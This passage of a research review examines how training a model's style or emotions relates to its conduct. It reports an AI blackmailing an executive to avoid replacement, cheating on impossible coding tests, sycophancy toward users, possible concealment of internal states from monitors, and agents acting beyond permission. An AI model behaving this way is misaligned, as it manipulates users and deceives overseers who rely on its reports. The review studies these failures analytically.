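Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads from the trained subject to others. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on the trained subject and 16% of the time elsewhere. If more training raised the rate on the trained subject to 84%, the rate elsewhere would rise to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and 26% with a slope of 0.37.

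When training changed all the layers, adjusting the learning rate or the length of training reduced how far the behaviour spread mainly by making the models learn it less well.

Training late layers could teach a model to give unsafe advice on the trained subject, but it hardly made Gemma calmer. This gives some support to Soligo and colleagues' view that Gemma's distress wasn't only a matter of wording. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, so training may have been most effective in Gemma's middle layers simply because those layers have more influence over what a model writes.

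Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the training changed. So if training a model to be warm accidentally makes it sycophantic too, the developer probably can't limit the sycophancy to the trained subject by training only the last few layers.

### Emotion directions that change conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion directions affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers ran this blackmail test on an earlier version of the model, because the released version too often recognised it as a test and did not attempt blackmail. In another test, the model had to write code for impossible requirements, which it could appear to meet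 only by cheating.

| Direction | Behaviour | Steering away from it | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Blackmail | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | Blackmail | 66% | 0% |
| Desperate | Cheating on code | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | Cheating on code | about 65% | about 10% |

Without steering, the model attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Moderate steering towards anger increased it, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

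Steering the model towards happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it harsher. Asked about paintings that supposedly predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. When the "loving" direction was added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and ended with a yellow heart. A single internal change made the tone warmer and the correction weaker. This fits the suggestion that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models learned more than a tone, but fine-tuning on warm replies may not shift a model along the same direction. Comparing those models' activations with those of a tone-neutral control would test whether it does.

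A model's behavior can also change without any sign in its style. When the researchers added the "desperate" direction, the model cheated more often on the coding tasks, but its reasoning could still read as calm and methodical. By contrast, when they steered it away from "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." while cheating.

### Could training teach a model to hide its state?

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes such masking as learned deception that could spread to other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues also worry that a model more capable than Gemma might hide something like anger towards a user and still act on it. They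 suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't manage its expression strategically. They particularly advise against removing emotion from a model's written reasoning, because that reasoning can help people monitor the model.

These warnings are predictions. The steering results show that internal activity and tone can differ, but not that training makes them differ. In Gemma, expression and the internal measure fell together, though penalising sad wording in a stronger model could have a different result.

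Detecting concealment is also difficult. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues whose characters sometimes hid their emotions. It identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing among 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A low reading from such a classifier wouldn't rule out concealment in a calm-sounding model.

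### Why a direction is not proof of feeling

A model needs some representation of grief to predict what a grieving character will write, whether or not it feels anything. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people with an emotion, without claiming that the model experiences anything.

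The directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, but this isn't strong evidence of feeling either. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) found the same broad arrangement in six Gemma 2 models. The main dimension correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and instruction tuning hardly changed the arrangement. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the fixed table that converts tokens into numbers before the first layer runs. Even these vectors correlated with the ratings at about 0.5, so some of the resemblance comes from how the models encode words.

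None of this shows that language models lack feelings. An active "desperate" direction can help predict blackmail either way.

### Persona features

Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after training without choosing a trait in advance. Wang et al. studied emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at once. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice or insecure code, then steered the original model with each one.

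The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made 57% of the model's answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. This is some of the best internal evidence for the persona selection model, because it shows that a feature representing a kind of character can produce the broad change in behavior.

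Six of the other nine strongest features had some connection with sarcasm, which is much closer to a style. Adding a feature for sarcastic advice made 43% of answers misaligned, and adding one for sarcasm and satire made 38% misaligned. But sarcastic writers often recommend terrible ideas that they don't mean, so these features may represent bad advice as well as a tone. Maiya and colleagues' sarcastic model still refused to help a user buy steroids, so training on sarcasm doesn't necessarily have the same effect as adding these features.

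Activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the feature using many of the same models. The feature is more promising as an early warning. Its activity had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the researchers found no misalignment with their usual questions.

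### Do shifts along a persona vector predict behaviour?

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher only has to describe a trait in words. An automated process then produces text with and without the trait and subtracts the average activations for the text without it from those for the text with it. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor a model or counteract an unwanted shift after fine-tuning.

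In the 2025 paper that introduced these vectors, Runjin Chen and colleagues found that changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated with shifts along its vector.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, instead measured trait changes from models' answers. They fine-tuned two models on answers written in an evil character, and an LLM judge scored these models much higher on that trait than versions fine-tuned on incorrect advice. Training on the evil answers hardly affected the models' general knowledge, so lost ability doesn't explain the change.

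Those training answers openly displayed the trait, so the models unsurprisingly learned it. For style training, it would be more useful to test whether training on warm replies shifts a model along the sycophancy vector more than training on neutral replies does, and whether training on profane replies does the same along the "evil" vector.

### Changing a style along one direction

If style and conduct always changed together inside a model, it would be impossible to edit one and leave the other alone. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tried to do this without any training. They recorded a model's activations on 10,000 harmless instructions, with and without a system prompt asking for a style, and averaged the difference to get a direction r of length 1. They then changed the weight matrices W that write each layer's output:

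W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This multiplies the part of the output that lies along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubled that part.

The experiments covered eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, French and Chinese. On average, the edited Llama-3-8B used the requested style in 95% of its answers, compared with 82% after DPO and 99% with a system prompt. Its answers averaged 7.13 out of 10 for quality, down from 7.89 for the original model.

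| Llama-3-8B | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59.1% | 55.6% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 5% | 7% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | 25% | 25% |

Most abilities and safeguards therefore survived a large change in style, which is good evidence that they are at least partly separable from it. The exception is TruthfulQA, on which Qwen2.5-7B lost a similar amount. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit made the models slightly more willing to state unverified claims with confidence. They didn't compare it with an edit along an unrelated direction, so any edit this large to the weights might have caused the same loss. They also didn't test whether the edited models agreed more with mistaken users.

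The edited models often dropped their new style when refusing a harmful request, giving a short standard refusal instead. Xu and Sheng think the refusal direction was strong enough to overwhelm the style direction.

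## What happened when styles were trained into deployed chatbots

Researchers usually train one style into one model and stop there, but a company may train several personalities into the same model, use its replies to train later models, and release the models to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases that went wrong. In one, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and in the other, it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions.

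### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and the options used to include "Nerdy". The system prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful, wise mentor who is enthusiastic about science and avoids self-seriousness. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for replies that suited this personality. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the models' frequent metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures to that reward.

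OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

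Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the replies with creature words.

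### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. The company found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though the absolute increases could have been very different. To use invented figures, mentions could have risen from 80 to 160 per 10,000 replies with the prompt and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it.

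The matching rise is good evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also reported on a model trained without the Nerdy reward, since another part of the training could have encouraged mentions of creatures in both kinds of reply.

Later training reinforced the habit. The reward made goblins more common in the model's replies, and OpenAI used some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again. An experiment that fine-tunes a model only once can't show a habit passing from one model to the next.

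OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removed the instruction for users who wanted the goblin references back.

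In this case, a style clearly spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the models' values or conduct also changed, but the company reports no test of either.

The case is also relevant to inoculation prompting. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so it gave the model a reason to use the metaphors that didn't apply to its normal writing. The habit still spread to other replies, though goblins were far rarer there. It may have spread because the prompt asked for playfulness in general and never mentioned goblins.

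### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version changed in its conduct, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. According to its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

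A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

R = (1 − w)q + wa

where q is the score from the main reward signal, a is the score for user approval and w is the weight on approval. Let an honest criticism of a bad business plan have q = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and let a flattering reply have q = 0.5 and a = 0.9. With no weight on approval, honesty wins by 0.8 to 0.5. With equal weights, flattery wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The change happens when w passes about 0.43.

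A reward for users' approval can teach a model both warmth and agreement if users like both, even if neither causes the other. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiments come closer to isolating the effect of tone, because they involved no such reward. To separate the effects of tone and reward in GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to train one version with the personality changes but not the approval reward, and another with the reward but not the personality changes. It has published no such comparison.

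Before the release, however, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. The company released the update despite the testers' warnings and later called this the wrong decision.

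*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users in an A/B test preferred a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

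After OpenAI withdrew HH, users got GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore underestimate how far ChatGPT had moved from its earlier behaviour.

### A warmer GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. OpenAI soon made it warmer, adding remarks such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*).

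This is the clearest report of a deployed model becoming warmer without a side effect, but OpenAI gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that the company hadn't explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy.

Results from later tests of the warmer model look much worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 15 August version gave acceptable replies in 27% of difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and in 51% of those involving unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. An October update raised these figures to 93% and 98%.

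There is not enough evidence to blame the warmth for the low scores, because OpenAI published no scores for GPT-5 from before the warmth update. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it designed the October update to improve replies to people in distress.

### Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.1

Two releases in November 2025 have better before-and-after figures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue" than Grok 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. The table gives rates of bad replies, so lower is better. The Grok 4.1 figures are for the version that reasons before it answers.

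| New model | Test | Previous model | New model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Sycophancy when a user gives misleading information | 7% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 | Lying under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Delusions, psychosis or mania | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Harassment | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Hate | 19.4% | 10.3% |
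| GPT-5.1 Instant | Attempts to get round safeguards | 15.0% | 2.4% |

The Grok result closely resembles what Ibrahim and colleagues found, since the sycophancy test uses questions with right answers and users who suggest wrong ones. The version of Grok 4.1 that answers directly did worse still, at 23%. The Decoder notes that both versions also ranked highest on a test of emotional intelligence. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic, and reported that this training helped, so something else about the new model probably made it more sycophantic.

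The conversational style could have caused that, but xAI changed other things too. According to LLM Stats, a site that compares models, the company used reinforcement learning to optimise style, personality, helpfulness and alignment together. xAI (2026) describes training a later model, Grok 4.20, with a lower reward whenever a judge model detects behaviour such as deception or sycophancy.

GPT-5.1 Instant got worse at handling emotional conversations but better at avoiding harassment and hate. A warmer manner might produce that pattern, while general damage to its safeguards would not. But the model also did slightly worse on sexual and violent content, where warmth is a less obvious cause. It also differed from its predecessor in how it followed instructions and when it reasoned. Early figures from real use suggested a small improvement on mental health and worse results on emotional reliance,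 but statistical confidence in both was low.

### Training Claude to push back

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in attributing differences in sycophancy to warmth. In December 2025, it described a test in which its models took over real conversations where older Claude models had sometimes been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. The company thinks the results reflect a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back, which some testers found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

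But the three models differ in more than how much they push back, and a second test gave a different result. In long simulated conversations, all three scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1, so reducing pushback in Opus 4.5 evidently didn't make it sycophantic in general. Avoiding a bad pattern and recovering from one may depend on different parts of the training, as with the calm version of Gemma.

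The effects of training can also spread in a direction the developer wants. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, which was half as sycophantic on that subject as Opus 4.6 and also less sycophantic on other subjects. This training targeted the advice itself, so the result is weak evidence about tone, but it suggests that developers can correct sycophancy directly without making a model colder.

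### An instruction to be brief

The cleanest comparison in a deployed product tested an instruction in the system prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The instruction had lowered performance on one of those tests by 3% in both models examined, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

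The drop was small and affected ability rather than values. Still, the company missed it for weeks because its first set of tests was too narrow, even though it had good reason to look for side effects.

### Strengths and limits of company evidence

Companies can detect effects that are too rare to appear in a small experiment. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated to be 560,000 people. A test with a few hundred conversations would probably include none of these users. Deployed models are also trained with reinforcement learning on many competing rewards, whereas most of the experiments on style use supervised fine-tuning on a single dataset.

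An A/B test can give a company something like a control group by assigning users to different versions at random. But OpenAI used the GPT-4o test mainly to learn which version people liked, and its tests of GPT-5.1 were too small to measure rare harms precisely. Even a large A/B test compares whole updates, so it can't isolate the effect of tone unless only the tone changed.

The published scores are also hard to check. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in OpenAI's October document and 0.688 in its November one, so the test or the grading must have changed. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what these tests contain.

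Companies choose which problems to publish, and the goblin problem is an easy one to admit. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed that its AI agents had written to outside websites, and it promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour. Outside researchers had already published their own account, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

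Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission. The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let behaviour problems block a release, but the report does not link Astra's problems to a change of style.

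In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* collected reports of ChatGPT swearing without being prompted. The reports are anecdotes, with no count of how often this happened and no test of whether ChatGPT's advice also changed. Outsiders could test the current model's advice, but only OpenAI could retrain the same model without the change that introduced the swearing, for comparison.
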